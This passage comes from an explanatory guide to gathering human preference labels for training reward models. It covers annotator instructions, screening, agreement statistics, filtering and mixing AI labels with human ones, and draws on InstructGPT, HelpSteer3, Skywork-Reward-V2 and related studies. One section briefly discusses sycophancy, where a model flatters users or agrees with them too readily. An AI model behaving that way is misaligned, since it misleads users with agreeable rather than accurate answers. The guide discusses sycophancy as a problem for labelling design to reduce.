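| An exercise of authority | As a representative of the public, how do you think the assistant should respond? | Accept the group's decision | Political controversy |

The choice also affects who should answer. For extension, a team can select people who agree with its researchers, but doing that for the authority model would defeat the purpose, because the annotators would represent only the company. Written instructions can't give annotators authority either. The annotators have to be a random or representative group, and the company has to agree to be bound by their judgments. An ordinary vendor workforce doesn't meet those conditions.

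OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences, and they selected labelers partly for agreement with them. But Coyne criticizes the instructions for requesting "helpful, truthful, and harmless" outputs without making clear whether labelers should apply company policy, their own values or society's. Coyne thinks such vagueness may partly explain why annotators often disagree.

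Coyne recommends dividing the work by attribute, with separate instructions and sometimes separate annotators for style, facts and contested values. The argument is philosophical, and Coyne calls for experiments on how the instructions affect judgements. Coyne also leaves open how to combine the answers when, say, the more accurate response is the more offensive one. Still, deciding whose standard applies takes little effort, and the team then knows which disagreements to correct and which to preserve. For most product work, extension suits tone and format, while factual questions need evidence.

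### What good instructions contain

Companies rarely publish their labelling instructions. OpenAI released the InstructGPT instructions in 2022 and later deleted them, but Lambert recovered a copy and put it online. NVIDIA included the HelpSteer3-Preference instructions in its paper. The two sets of instructions handle the same problems differently.

Good instructions begin by explaining what the label is for. OpenAI told labelers that users had submitted the tasks, and defined "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless". For borderline cases, it told them to ask themselves which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant trying to help them. This gives labelers a concrete situation to imagine, but also encourages them to apply their own taste. NVIDIA's instructions instead start with a procedure in which labelers flag unsuitable tasks, rate each response on five attributes, then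 rank the pair and explain their choice.

Annotators also need to know which criteria take priority when they conflict. OpenAI's published instructions for InstructGPT's final evaluations put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness for most tasks. Labelers could still prefer the more helpful output if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medical advice. While collecting training data, however, OpenAI had told labelers to put helpfulness first, so anyone who copies the published instructions to train a reward model would be using a different priority from the one behind InstructGPT's training labels.

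NVIDIA puts overall helpfulness first, followed by correctness, clarity, length and complexity. Since the helpfulness rating already takes the other attributes into account, the rest of the order matters mainly when two responses are equally helpful. NVIDIA also ties the strength of preference to the ratings. For example, a difference of at least two points on the five-point helpfulness scale justifies "much better". With a shared threshold, the use of that label depends less on each annotator's temperament.

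Worked examples make rules clearer. In NVIDIA's example, the question is who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. One response correctly names Spain but gives the wrong date and city. The other gives the right date and city but names England. Annotators should prefer the first response, even though it has more mistakes, because it answers the question correctly. The example shows how to judge errors by their effect instead of counting them. A useful set of examples would also include pairs that the team's own members disagreed on at first.

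Instructions on checking facts should cover which sources annotators may use, how much time they have and how to treat outdated information. NVIDIA lets annotators use a search engine and freely accessible sources, but forbids copying AI-generated text. It set July 2024 as the date for judging whether an answer was current, and an outdated answer loses points unless it states the date it applies to. Hosking and colleagues' results suggest that permission to search is of little use unless annotators are also paid for the time it takes.

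Finally, annotators need a way to skip items they can't judge. Ghafouri and colleagues found one person who rated the same exchange, "Hello" and a standard greeting in reply, as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The exchange gave no basis for a stable preference, but the annotator still had to enter a number. A skip button would have kept these three meaningless ratings out of the data. The team should ask for a reason with each skip, so that it can distinguish trivial prompts from confusing or dangerous ones and notice people who skip whatever looks difficult.

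NVIDIA's annotators flag and skip tasks that contain private information, require a skill they weren't hired for, or request unsafe content or medical, legal or financial advice. They can also mark both responses as invalid, and a single such mark removes the pair. These exclusions explain much of the difference between the two documents. OpenAI kept sensitive prompts, so it needed rules for weighing helpfulness against harm, while NVIDIA removed most of those conflicts before the comparison. A reward model trained only on NVIDIA's data would have few examples of how to respond to requests for medical advice.

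### Conversations, response order and the prompt's author

In a conversation with several turns, annotators can judge every response or only the last. NVIDIA asks them to judge only the last, given everything before it. If the conversation starts with nonsense, annotators judge how well the last response deals with it. They may also assume that the conversation will continue, so a clarifying question can be better than an immediate answer.

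This method lets a team reuse existing conversations, but the earlier turns may not fit together. NVIDIA kept the users' messages and replaced the assistant's earlier replies with text from other models, so a user's message could respond to something that was no longer in the conversation. Wang and colleagues read roughly a hundred of these conversations and concluded that such mismatches were rare.

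When annotators choose a response at every turn, the conversation normally continues from the chosen one. Each conversation then produces several comparisons, and later user messages respond to what the model wrote. Lambert warns that splitting conversations into many training examples can bias the data. A few long conversations may count for more than many short ones unless the team limits the number of examples per conversation or reweights them.

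The interface should randomise which response appears on the left. If the newer model always appears on the right, a habit of choosing the left looks like a preference for the older model. In NVIDIA's data, the average preference was −0.003 on a scale from −3 to +3, so there was almost no overall lean towards either position. For code it was −0.128, a small lean towards the first response but too large to be chance across 8,857 pairs. Wang and colleagues can't say whether annotators favoured the first position or better models appeared there more often. Randomising the order and recording it would separate these explanations. Repeating a few pairs with the sides swapped would also show whether individual annotators change their answers.

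It is less clear whether the person who writes a prompt should judge the responses. The writer knows what they meant, while the InstructGPT labelers, who often worked with other people's prompts, marked 7.9% of the reward model's training prompts as ambiguous. But the writer may prefer a response that agrees with their opinion. Lambert credits the AI researcher John Schulman with inspiring the question of whether giving the two jobs to different people would reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily.

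Separating the jobs of writing prompts and choosing between responses is difficult in a live conversation, which can't continue until someone chooses. As a compromise, the prompt author can choose during the conversation, and other annotators can then judge a sample of the same pairs without seeing those choices. If authors favour agreeable responses more often than the other annotators do, the team can separate the jobs for prompts that express an opinion.

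### A sample instruction

This instruction for the presentation pair treats tone as the company's decision, so it uses the extension model, and it adds a factual check.

> Someone is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. Read their message and both replies. We are training an assistant to follow our guidelines, so choose the reply that better fits these rules, even if you prefer the other one. Accurate and safe advice comes first. Next, look for advice the person can use before tomorrow. If both replies pass those tests, choose the one more likely to calm them down. Choose a blunt reply with good advice over a kind reply with no useful advice. Don't reward length for its own sake. If you aren't sure that a claim is true, look it up. We pay for up to five extra minutes. Don't use a chatbot to check facts or choose a reply. Select one: A much better, A slightly better, no real difference,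 B slightly better, B much better. In one sentence, name the difference that decided it. Skip the pair if you can't understand the message or if both replies are unusable, and tell us which reason applies. If the person may be in danger, use the safety flag instead.

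## Selecting annotators and measuring the reliability of their labels

Clear instructions don't guarantee reliable labels. An annotator may misread the instructions, lose concentration after several hundred pairs or ask a chatbot to choose. Two careful annotators may also understand the task the same way and still prefer different replies. A team therefore needs checks that catch careless work without discarding labels that reflect honest disagreement.

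### Hiring and training

For InstructGPT, OpenAI gave candidates a four-part test. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked responses, wrote replies to delicate prompts, and listed the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech. The researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own and scored the written replies from 1 to 7. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, they aimed for 75% agreement on flags and on rankings and a writing score of 6. These cutoffs were soft, and the researchers used their judgement to choose the final group of about 40 contractors.

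A screening test needs more questions than one might expect. A candidate who would agree with the researchers on 80% of pairs in the long run has a 19% chance of scoring below 75% on a 50-pair test, but less than a 4% chance on a 200-pair test. A short test can still screen out people who are close to guessing, and a paid training round can provide the remaining evidence.

Wang and colleagues report that NVIDIA's first HelpSteer project screened annotators with a course and preliminary assignments, and only those who passed could join. For HelpSteer3-Preference, the vendors also required a relevant degree for science questions, software engineering work experience for code, and fluency in the language for non-English tasks.

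After the training round, the annotators should meet to discuss the pairs they disagreed on. It helps to have each person explain their choice before anyone reveals the team's answer, because people tend to adopt an answer once they've heard it. The meeting can also expose different readings of "helpful". OpenAI answered labelers' questions in a shared chat room and amended instructions that proved confusing. Each amendment should be dated so that reviewers can later tell a change in the rules from a change in the annotators. More than 6,400 people worked on HelpSteer3-Preference, and at that size the vendor's team leaders have to hold the meetings.

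### Checking the work as it comes in

Hidden questions with known answers go into the ordinary queue. Some should be obvious, such as a pair with one off-topic response, to test whether the annotator is reading. Others should test a rule from the instructions, such as preferring a blunt reply with good advice to a kind reply with none. Someone who guesses on ten two-option questions has about a 5% chance of getting at least eight right, so a score on ten questions can justify a closer look at an annotator's work but not a dismissal. Coyne points out that testing people against the designers' labels makes sense when annotators stand in for the designers. Those labels can't serve as correct answers when the question is what the public finds offensive.

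Giving annotators some items twice shows how consistent their labels are. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a different session. They also recommend 15 to 20 repeats per person, so at a 5% rate an annotator has to label 300 to 400 items before the result is informative. Even 20 repeats give only a rough estimate, with a margin of error of about 18 percentage points for someone who repeats their choice 80% of the time. In the earlier $480,000 budget, repeating 5% of the 120,000 labels would cost $24,000.

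Averages over a whole project can hide drift, a gradual change in how people apply the instructions. A team can prepare a few hundred reference pairs, mix a different handful into each week's work, and track accuracy on them alongside the rate of ties, the time spent per pair and how consistently people label repeated pairs. If everyone's answers shift after a new version of the instructions, the wording is the likely cause. Someone should review a person's recent labels if only that person's answers shift. *HelpSteer* (2023) reports at least two human reviews of every annotation in the original dataset, as well as automated checks. Reviewing every annotation is expensive, and a random sample is enough to detect drift.

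Annotators who paste in a chatbot's judgement are harder to detect, and a high agreement rate can make them look reliable. In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) had three PhD students and six language models compare responses to the same 300 Chinese prompts. The students agreed with one another on 77% to 80% of pairs, and the models on 90% to 96%. Annotators who all consult chatbots would probably agree more often than those who don't, and a bonus for agreeing with colleagues would reward them for using chatbots.

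An annotator can agree closely with a model without cheating. One of the students agreed with the models on 83% to 90% of pairs but with the other two students on only 79% and 80%. Better warning signs are near-identical phrases in several annotators' written reasons, large blocks of pasted text, and long responses judged within seconds. The team can then ask the annotator to work through a few new pairs on a call and explain each choice.

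### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which two annotators make the same choice. Suppose two people label the same 200 pairs, and each picks the left response half the time:

| | Second annotator picks left | Second annotator picks right |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator picks left | 75 | 25 |
| First annotator picks right | 25 | 75 |

They agree on 150 pairs, so raw agreement is 75%. But if both had chosen at random, they would have picked left together on 25% of pairs and right together on another 25%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this 50% chance agreement. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

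$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.75 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.50$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With 200 pairs, the margin of error on this kappa is about 0.12, so the true value could be 0.4 or 0.6.

The same 75% agreement can produce quite different kappas. If two annotators judge whether responses are safe and each answers yes 80% of the time, chance agreement is 68% and kappa is 0.22. If they instead compare pairs of responses and each calls a quarter of the pairs ties, splitting the rest evenly between left and right, chance agreement is 34% and kappa is 0.62.

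Kappa can also be low when two sets of labels have similar totals. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of Anthropic's public preference data, compares two rounds of labels for the same 400 items. The two rounds had 184 and 183 unhelpful responses, and 162 and 170 harmful ones. Kappa was 0.50, which with those totals means the labels differed on roughly 30% of the items.

Ordinary kappa counts a disagreement between "A slightly better" and "B slightly better" the same as a larger one between "A much better" and "B slightly better". Quadratic-weighted kappa weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two labels. On a scale from 0 to 4, a gap of four points counts 16 times as much as a gap of one.

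Krippendorff's alpha allows any number of annotators, missing labels and any measure of distance between answers, so it suits a vendor workforce in which different people label each pair. It is 1 − $D_o$/$D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected after shuffling everyone's labels together. In the 200-pair example, $D_o$ is 0.25 and $D_e$ is just over 0.50, so alpha is also 0.50. *HelpSteer2* (2024) chose Cohen's kappa instead because its 1,000 annotators rarely labelled the same items, but alpha doesn't need two people to share many items.

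The reliability score depends on the distance used to compare labels. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, had three researchers list the causes of disagreements between annotators. Kappa was 0.59 when only identical lists counted as agreement, and alpha was 0.68 when overlapping lists received partial credit.

### Published agreement rates

| Dataset or project | People compared | Agreement | Options and filtering |
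|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries, 2020 | Researchers with one another | 73% ± 4 | Short summaries |
| InstructGPT | Screened labelers | 72.6% ± 1.5 | Rankings of 4 to 9 responses |
| InstructGPT | Unscreened labelers | 77.3% ± 1.3 | Labelers who supplied no training data |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Researchers with crowdworkers | About 63% | No selection by agreement |
| Jin and colleagues | Three PhD students | 77% to 80% | Ties allowed |
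| HelpSteer3-Preference | 3 to 5 annotators per pair | Weighted kappa 0.890 | Outlying votes and disputed pairs removed |
| HelpSteer2 | 3 to 5 annotators per pair | Weighted kappa 0.389 | All votes kept |
| MultiPref | 4 annotators per pair | Weighted kappa 0.268 | All votes kept |

The 2020 figure, from work by Stiennon and colleagues, shows that researchers on the same project can disagree about a quarter of the time. The table can't be used to rank the projects by quality, because some figures are percentages and others correct for chance. Anthropic also compared crowdworkers with its researchers, while OpenAI compared labelers with one another. The tasks differed in difficulty too, and even careful annotators agree less often when the two outputs in a pair are close in quality.

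Filtering makes the largest difference to measured agreement. Wang and colleagues kept the three votes on each HelpSteer3-Preference pair that agreed most, then removed pairs where even those votes differed by more than two points. If five people chose between A and B by flipping coins, at least three would always match, so keeping the three closest votes would turn pure noise into perfect agreement. The effect is weaker on a six-step scale and with fewer than five votes, but filtering still raises measured agreement. The 0.890 is useful to someone training on the released labels because it measures how consistent they are, but it doesn't measure how often the annotators agreed before the filtering.

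HelpSteer2 shows roughly how much filtering annotations can raise measured agreement. Kappa for its helpfulness ratings rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after quality measures that included keeping only the three closest ratings. For pairwise preferences, Wang and colleagues report agreement of 0.878 after filtering, while Zhang and colleagues got 0.389 after restoring the discarded annotations. Zhang and colleagues also inferred preferences from differences in ratings, so filtering probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

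A team that reports annotator agreement should therefore give both raw agreement and alpha, calculated before any filtering, and state the number of options and how it counted ties. These figures are also useful later, because noisy labels limit the accuracy a reward model can reach on a test set.

### Selecting for agreement or for variety

In its 2022 project, Anthropic chose annotators by their writing, whereas OpenAI chose them by their agreement with its researchers. Anthropic invited US-based workers with a "master" qualification on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small tasks, to hold conversations with its models. It then spot-checked the writing of the most prolific workers and invited those with the most sophisticated and varied conversations to stay. Anthropic guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well, and largely let them decide what "helpful" meant. It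 expected varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" to be worth about as much as a smaller dataset with closer checks.

Anthropic's models improved a great deal with this data, so 63% agreement with researchers doesn't prevent RLHF from working. But crowdworkers often preferred responses with web links that didn't work, when a simple check would have shown that the links were broken. The data also came mostly from a small group. At the time of the spot-checks, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of it, an average of 4% each, which is enough for one person's habits to affect the reward model. A cap on each annotator's share would reduce that risk.

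OpenAI's results don't show that screening raises agreement either. The labelers it hired without a test agreed with one another more often than the screened ones, 77.3% against 72.6%. OpenAI also split its screened labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the groups they were trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the remaining group 69.6% of the time. Most of what the models learned therefore carried over to other labelers, but those labelers had all passed the same test, so the result is weak evidence about the wider public.

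Neither company compared its method with the other's on the same task, so the choice depends on whose standard the labels should record. Selecting annotators by agreement suits labels that should follow company guidelines, but not labels that should record users' own preferences. Spot-checks of effort suit both.

### What happens when a team removes inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues made the most direct attempt to measure how inconsistent annotators affect the result. Most of their evidence comes from *PluriHarms*, for which Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) recruited 100 people online and had each rate the same 150 prompts on a 100-point scale.

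Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency in two ways. First, they used a language model's numerical representations of the text to find similar prompts, and counted how often one person's ratings of two similar prompts differed by at least 15 points. This happened in 240 of 673 cases (36%). But only three of the seven prompt pairs were the reworded requests described earlier. In the other four, one prompt was worse than the other, so a gap in ratings could be correct. For the reworded pairs, ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases.

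The researchers also examined PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies and sometimes scored the same reply twice. They looked at 44 cases where the two scores for an identical reply differed by at least 15 points. They judged that 25 involved content nobody would have a real preference about, such as a greeting, and that in 14 more the person could reasonably have weighed different considerations each time. For example, a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model received 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. These classifications are the researchers' interpretation. The sample also contains only inconsistent cases, so it can't be used to show how common such ratings are.

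For the second measure, the researchers sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm, and calculated the variance of each person's ratings within each theme. They divided this by the average variance of same-sized random sets of that person's ratings. If someone's privacy ratings have a variance of 300 and the random sets average 600, the ratio is 0.5. A ratio near 1 means that knowing a prompt's theme doesn't help predict how the person will rate it.

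People with lower ratios gave higher harm ratings (correlation −0.65), and the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.19 points higher on average than the less consistent half. To measure the effect on majority labels, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and counted a prompt as harmful if most of them rated it above 50. They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators changed the majority label for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by over 13 points.

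Both figures seem to overstate the effect of filtering. The 13 points are the gap between the two halves, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by about half as much, or 6.6 points. The labels of 17 of the 150 prompts flipped when all five annotators came from the more consistent half, and 11 flipped when all five came from the less consistent half. Together that is 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the published figure appears to add the two experiments. Only the first 17, about 11%, flipped because of filtering. This is still a large change for a safety dataset, though removing a random half of the annotators would probably flip some borderline prompts too.

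The ratio may also make careful annotators look inconsistent. Li and colleagues chose prompts that range from benign to clearly harmful, so two prompts on the same theme can deserve very different ratings. Someone who rates a harmless privacy question 10 and a dangerous one 90 looks less consistent than someone who rates every privacy prompt about 80. People who react to the topic rather than the specific prompt would therefore get low ratios and also rate more prompts as harmful. This could produce part of the correlation even if everyone's preferences were stable.

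Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model. In their statistical model of the ratio, differences between themes account for about half of the variation that personal characteristics don't explain, while differences between people account for only 11%. A team with inconsistent labels may therefore gain more by fixing the instructions for a few difficult topics than by dismissing annotators.

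### Error, ambiguity and differences of value

If most disagreements were mistakes, taking a majority vote would be enough. To find out, Zhang and colleagues examined pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 on which annotators had chosen opposite sides, leaving out those where everyone expressed only a tie or a slight preference. Such pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. Three researchers then classified the causes in 50 pairs from each dataset, allowing more than one cause per pair:

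| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Different views on length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Different views on format | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Different artistic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Different views on technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two refusals worded differently | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Style caused far more disagreement than errors did. When asked whether gold or silver makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53, and annotators split over which response was better. The prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server" produced one response that described a database server and one that imitated its command line. Both are reasonable readings of the prompt, so relabelling the pair would produce another split. The percentages are rough because there were only 50 pairs per dataset, but the researchers'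 conclusion that most disagreements aren't simple noise doesn't depend on exact percentages.

The right remedy depends on the cause. For the presentation pair it might look like this:

| Cause | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Error | One annotator missed that the warm reply gives the wrong day for the talk | Relabel the pair and check more of that person's work |
| Ambiguous prompt | The user doesn't say whether the slides are finished | Rewrite the prompt, or tell annotators how to treat missing information |
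| Difference of values | Both annotators understand the replies, but one values frankness more and the other comfort | Keep the spread of votes |

To find out why annotators disagreed, a reviewer can read their written reasons without seeing who voted for which reply. If any of the reasons contradict a checkable fact, someone made an error. If the annotators assumed different things about the user, the prompt is ambiguous. If they describe the replies in the same way but prefer different ones, the difference is probably one of taste or values. The company can settle some of those differences itself. For example, if annotators split over length and the company wants short answers, it can add a rule to the instructions and have the pair relabelled.

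### Combining the votes

A majority vote works well when there is a right answer and people make independent mistakes. If each annotator is right 85% of the time, two of them agree on about 75% of pairs, as in the kappa example, and a majority vote of three is right 94% of the time. But the calculation fails if annotators share a misconception, such as trusting any confident response, and it is meaningless for questions of taste.

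Suppose three of five annotators prefer a warm reply and two prefer a blunt one. Training on the majority label alone pushes the two replies' scores as far apart as the model allows. Using all five votes instead sets a target of 60% for the probability that the warm reply is preferred, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.41 under the Bradley–Terry formula. Coyne considers a single label appropriate for the designers' own judgements and often for facts, but recommends using the share of votes to learn what a community thinks. If annotators have real authority to decide, how to count their votes is a question of fairness, and majority rule is only a starting point.

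Training on individual votes helps only if the reward model can represent disagreement. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref and tested whether the models could tell a divisive pair from one on which annotators agreed. On a measure where random guessing scores 0.5, an ordinary Bradley–Terry model scored 0.458 when trained on majority labels and 0.438 when trained on every vote. A model that predicted both an average score and a variance for each response scored 0.615. It also picked the preferred response as often as the ordinary model did, about 66% of the time. A team with an ordinary reward model should still store the individual votes, to set aside divisive pairs now and to train a better model later.

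### Whether filtering removes minority views

Critics of filtering worry that it removes legitimate minority views along with careless work, and they are right about filters that drop annotators for often disagreeing with the majority. Someone who always prefers the blunt reply, for reasons they can explain, would be dropped despite being reliable. Li and colleagues found that some disagreement is systematic. People with more experience of online abuse rated prompts as more harmful, while men, liberals and people with more education rated them as less harmful. Such traits and their combinations explained only about 7% of the variation in ratings, but averaging more votes would hide these differences.

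Filtering annotators by how often they agree with themselves is safer, because someone who consistently disagrees with the majority still passes. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that age, education, politics and other traits barely predicted an annotator's inconsistency ratio, so a filter based on it wouldn't obviously target a demographic group. It could still remove some of a viewpoint's supporters, because people can share a view without sharing a demographic trait. Annotators with high ratios were more permissive on average, and removing them made the remaining labels stricter. If permissiveness is a legitimate position, the filter left it less well represented.

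Exact repeats avoid the problem with themes but can penalise people who are torn. Someone who would choose the warm reply 75% of the time will make the same choice on two separate occasions only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625). A cutoff of 80% would exclude them for having a weak preference, even though that preference is useful information.

The team should therefore base exclusions on repeated pairs that differ clearly in quality, where a careful person should rarely change their mind. If an annotator is inconsistent on close or contested pairs, it is better to give those labels less weight than to exclude the annotator. Ghafouri and colleagues also advise reviewing people's work before excluding them. The team should then compare the labels before and after the exclusions. If the remaining annotators are noticeably stricter, or more inclined towards one style, the filter has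 changed the standard that the reward model will learn, and the team should review the excluded labels before training on the rest.

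## Combining AI labels with human ones and cleaning the dataset

Human labels are expensive, and even careful annotators often disagree. In *Lecture 7*, Lambert estimates that a preference label from a language model costs less than a cent. At that price, the 120,000 labels in the earlier $480,000 budget would cost under $1,200.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) describes the basic method for labeling preferences with an AI model. The prompt explains the task and shows both responses, sometimes with worked examples or a request to reason first. The researchers take the model's probabilities for the tokens "1" and "2" and rescale them to sum to one. If the probabilities are 0.56 and 0.24, the label is a 70% preference for the first response.

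Lambert repeats a rule of thumb that human labels are noisier and AI labels are more biased. A reward model can average out noise. Suppose people prefer the warm reply to the presentation prompt in 90% of comparisons, but annotators mislabel a random 20%. The warm reply still wins 74% of the labels (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), so the reward model learns the right direction. But if an AI labeller favours any reply with bullet points, collecting more of its labels only reinforces that bias in the reward model.

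AI labels are therefore safest where the answer can be checked. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) reports that models were more reliable than human annotators on mathematics and code, because few annotators were experts in every topic. A judge combining all the team's labelling models scored 89.6% on a test of objective correctness, compared with 87.2% for the team's best reward model. On a test made from real users' preferences, the judge scored 75.7% and the reward model 79.8%. People are still needed for matters of taste, and for any label meant to record what a particular group thinks.

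### How Skywork-Reward-V2 combines the two

Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Language models wrote most of the text, and the labels varied widely in quality. In an early test, adding 12 million of these pairs without checking them barely improved a reward model. The team's pipeline uses a small number of human judgements to determine which of the other labels to trust.

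It starts with a core of human-verified preference pairs. For each pair, a model first writes notes on the type of task, how objective and controversial it is, what the user wants and how to compare the responses. For the presentation pair, the model might note that a good reply gives steps the person can take before tomorrow. Annotators correct the notes and choose a response. They have to check facts with a search engine and may consult chatbots, but they make the final decision.

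Fewer than 20 annotators labelled 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in total. Liu and colleagues put the cost at $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, but some of the annotators were authors working unpaid, so other teams would probably pay more.

The team then finds pairs for AI labellers to work on. It trains a reward model on AI-labelled pairs and tests it on the human-verified ones. For each human-verified pair, the team retrieves similar pairs from the unverified pool, and it retrieves more when the reward model does worse. If *p* is the probability that the reward model gives to the human choice, the team retrieves eight pairs when *p* is 0.5 or less, and 8 × (1 − *p*), rounded up, when *p* is higher. For example, it retrieves four pairs when *p* is 0.6 and one when *p* is 0.95.

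A second search finds up to eight human-verified pairs that resemble each new pair, which go into the AI labellers' prompt as examples. For instance, the prompt for a pair about nerves before a job interview might include the annotators' decision on the presentation pair. Several models label each new pair, some more than once, and the team combines their votes. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs.

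The scaled-up stage processes the remaining tens of millions of pairs without further human work. If the best reward model so far agrees with a pair's existing label, the pair keeps that label. Otherwise the AI labellers choose the label, again using human-verified examples. The team also trains a "gold" reward model on human-verified pairs alone. A further filter keeps a pair only if its original label matches the choice of the gold model and the choice of either the best reward model or the AI labellers. The final dataset has 26 million pairs.

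To compare labelling methods, Liu and colleagues relabelled the human-verified pairs in four ways and measured agreement with the original labels:

| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| Models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| Models with human curation and retrieved examples | 93% | 84% |

The last row doesn't show that guided models are more accurate than people. The original labels came from people who used AI tools, which puts people without those tools at a disadvantage. The retrieved examples came from the same annotators, so they may have helped the models copy that group's habits. Annotators had discarded pairs they couldn't decide on, so the figures are weak evidence about the hardest cases.

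The effect on reward models is stronger evidence for human guidance. After eight rounds, average scores on public benchmarks were:

| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| Original labels, unfiltered | 72.2 |
| Filtered by models without human guidance | 74.2 |
| The same, plus rejected pairs with their labels flipped | 74.5 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 79.0 |
| The same, plus rejected pairs with their labels flipped | 83.0 |

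Human guidance added 4.8 points when the team only filtered the data and 8.5 when it also flipped labels. The gain also depended on how the annotators worked. In a separate test on one round of data, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score by 0.4 points. Adding the notes increased the gain to 1.1 points, and the full procedure with search and AI tools increased it to 3.2. The three groups of pairs had differed by up to 0.6 points beforehand, so the 0.4-point gain may be due to chance.

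The final 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, against 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. When used for RLHF, it trained a Llama 3.1 8B policy that averaged 40.9 on four chat benchmarks, compared with 34.4 for one trained with the team's older 27-billion-parameter reward model. Liu and colleagues couldn't afford the strongest reasoning models for large-scale labelling, so today's models may need less human guidance than these results suggest.

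For planning, the team assumes prices of $0.50 for a human-verified pair, $0.05 for an AI-labelled pair and $0.01 for a pair in the scaled-up stage. A budget of $50,000 could then buy 50,000 human-verified pairs, 300,000 AI-labelled pairs and one million scaled-up pairs together. At the $4 per label assumed earlier, the human-verified pairs alone would cost $200,000.

### Sending each pair to a person or a model

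Skywork's method reuses each human label as an example for many similar pairs. Routing instead means choosing which individual pairs people should label. According to Lambert, *Hybrid Preferences*, by Miranda and colleagues (2025), found that the best mix sends hard pairs to people and most of the rest to a model.

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) tested one way to find the hard pairs. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model trained on those labels scores the same pairs. The researchers rank the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with each label. They trust the labels at the top and flip those at the very bottom, where the disagreement is strongest. People label the pairs just above those. The next reward model is trained on several copies of each human-labelled pair, together with the more trustworthy AI labels, and the process repeats.

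On Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, people labelled only 6% of the pairs, and accuracy on test pairs rose from 74.7% to 89.6%. On a dataset of Reddit summaries, labelling 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. The human labels had little effect by themselves. In a test that didn't repeat them and kept doubtful AI labels, five rounds raised accuracy on HH-RLHF only from 75.0% to 75.8%.

The 89.6% is surprisingly high, because Anthropic's reward model ranked only 67% to 74% of its test comparisons correctly. The labels that Xu and colleagues used as the human standard were probably more consistent than ordinary crowdworkers' choices, which would make routing look more efficient than it is with noisy annotators.

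The two methods work well together because the labels that people give to hard pairs can join the library of examples that guides the AI labellers. But routing only sends a pair to a person if something marks it as doubtful. If the AI labeller confidently mislabels a pair and the reward model learns the same error, the pair will usually stay at the trusted end of the ranking.

### Checking AI labels for bias and shared errors

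An AI labeller may favour whichever response comes first. Randomising the order stops this bias from favouring one model overall, but individual labels can still be wrong. Asking twice, with the responses swapped the second time, is safer. Jin and colleagues average the scores from both orders. *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (2024), which compares the behaviour of simulated agents instead of chat responses, discards a pair if the two answers conflict. For chat data, a conflict is also a good reason to send the pair to a human labeller.

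Models also tend to prefer text they wrote themselves. To check for this, a team can have people and the AI labeller judge the same few hundred pairs, each with one response from the labeller's model family. If people choose that family's response 50% of the time and the AI labeller chooses it 62% of the time, the labeller is probably biased towards its own style. Using a labeller from a different family than the models that wrote the responses reduces the problem.

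Inherited errors are harder to find because other models often make the same ones. In Jin and colleagues' comparison, the models nearly always agreed with one another but matched the three students on only 74% to 90% of pairs. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a similar gap for two kinds of automated judge, and more expensive versions didn't remove it. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), shared errors are more common between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. Switching to a more accurate labeller may therefore not remove the shared errors.

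Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how little a large panel adds. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, and the answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\varphi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = 2.18$$

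independent votes. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong on about 29 of 319 items. Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so the error rate on ordinary preference pairs may be lower, but a test on preference pairs also gave about two effective votes.

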